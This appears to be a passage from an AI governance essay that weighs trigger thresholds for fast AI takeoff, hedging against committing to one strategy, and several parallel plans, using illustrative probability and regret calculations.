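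A government that keeps its options open needs to know what would make it choose one. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that policymakers have the resources to act early and on a larger scale if necessary, respond quickly to change, and set risk thresholds that suit complex systems. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) adds that some measures that look infeasible today will later seem obviously urgent.

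The Centre for Future Generations used some measurable thresholds to build its scenarios, such as AI making AI research at least three times faster, one developer being a year ahead, and someone releasing the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP. Governments could also use these thresholds as triggers. The other thresholds in the table, and all the responses, are illustrative.

| Variable | Trigger | Planned response | Early enough in a fast takeoff? |
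|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | Tests put the nearest rival less than three months behind, or someone steals frontier weights | Stop relying on the lead, and move to talks and defense | Doubtful; public tests miss unreleased models, and a theft may go unnoticed |
| Lead | One developer is a year ahead | Put outside checks on the leader and offer rivals terms | Only if evaluators can test its unreleased models |
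| Takeoff speed | AI makes AI research three times faster | Pause further automation and activate prepared agreements | Only if companies report it within weeks and the response is ready |
| Balance in cyber | Attackers regularly exploit flaws before most users get the fix | Delay open releases and give defenders earlier access | Perhaps for protecting software, but not for old equipment that takes years to replace |
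| Balance in biology | A developer plans to release the weights of a model trained with more than 10^27 FLOP | Require tests of biological misuse before release | Yes for the warning, but the tests themselves may take months |

Some measurable events would be useless as triggers because nobody could confirm them until they were over. One example is a discontinuous takeoff, which the Centre defines as a developer going from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in less than a month.

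A threefold speed-up comes earlier, but may still leave little time to respond. Suppose research reaches three times today's pace and its speed then doubles every two months. If governments take four months to respond, AI will advance as much as it would in about 26 months at today's pace. Starting the response at 1.5 times today's pace would cut that to 13 months, but would probably cause more false alarms. Keeping the original trigger and preparing a response that takes only one month would cut it to less than four months. These numbers are illustrative, but preparation seems to matter more than finding the perfect trigger.

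The danger of late warnings also limits how long a government should wait. In the worked example, suppose the government gives up five points to prepare for every strategy and postpones its choice until it knows the regime. Suppose also that its regret is five if it learns the regime in time, but that learning too late results in a catastrophe. Waiting then has a lower maximum regret than a well-prepared slowdown only if the chance of learning too late is below about 24 percent. That chance could easily be higher in a fast takeoff, so a government that takes fast takeoff seriously should not plan to wait for proof.

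### The case against hedging

*Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power* (Webster, 2025) describes three camps in American national security. Sprinters expect AGI to bring profound disruption soon, marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, and skeptics compare it to the dot-com bubble. Webster thinks near-term American strategy should align with one of them. He says the United States should go all out to get AGI quickly if the sprinters are right.

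One reason to commit to a single strategy is that some strategies do little good without enough support. Suppose a slowdown and a resilience program each need at least 60 percent of the available money and staff to work. An even split would then make both fail, though it would let both succeed if each needed only 40 percent. Verification has this problem in an extreme form, because inspecting half of the large data centers leaves plenty of opportunity to cheat in the other half.

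A mixed strategy can also contain measures that cancel each other. For example, releasing open weights undermines a moratorium, and hardening data centers undermines deterrence by sabotage.

Deals and deterrence create a harder problem, because they work only if others believe that a government is committed. In the earlier trust dilemma, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 40 percent likely to do the same. Suppose the United States signs an agreement but keeps a crash program ready in case the agreement fails. If this lowers China's estimate of the chance that the United States will hold back from 60 to 30 percent, China should race, and the American hedge would have caused the failure it was meant to guard against. A threat of sabotage also becomes less credible if the government making it keeps looking for ways to avoid carrying it out.

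### Several plans and several actors

Supporters of "breadth-first" planning reply that committing to one plan is usually riskier than it looks. If a plan needs eight steps to succeed, and each has an 80 percent chance once the previous ones have succeeded, the whole plan has only a 17 percent chance. A broader plan includes measures that can work when others fail. Google's April 2025 AI safety plan does this to some extent, with measures to keep a model from pursuing the wrong goals and others to limit the damage if those fail.

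Suppose three plans each have a 40 percent chance of success. If their chances are independent, there is a 78 percent chance that at least one succeeds. But plans for AI can share a weakness. Suppose a fast takeoff is 50 percent likely and would make all three fail, while in a slow takeoff each has an independent 80 percent chance. Each plan still has a 40 percent chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to about 50 percent. Adding a fourth plan that also needs a slow takeoff would hardly help. It would be better to improve the chances of success in a fast one, for example by building verification equipment early.

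Dividing the work partly answers the objection about spreading effort too thin. Companies can secure their model weights while diplomats negotiate and hospitals repair their software. Each can concentrate on one task, and everyone's future doesn't have to depend on a single forecast. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) similarly hope to turn polarized arguments into work on concrete strategies. Organizations with different forecasts can also study different strategies before anyone has to choose.

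A division of labor works well for research and preparation, but less well once governments have to act. A treaty binds the whole country, so sincere diplomats won't reassure a foreign government if American companies keep racing. Private groups may also all choose the same popular task and leave an essential one undone. And a division of labor can't contain an irreversible mistake, because if one company releases dangerous model weights, the release affects everyone.

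Governments can reduce the conflict between hedging and commitment by writing exit terms into their agreements. They could specify which violations would end an agreement, how long each side must wait before resuming development, and what reserve capacity each may keep. Rivals would then know the limits of the commitment before relying on it. The waiting period would still have to be longer than the other side needs to respond, and in a fast takeoff nobody could be sure how long that would be.
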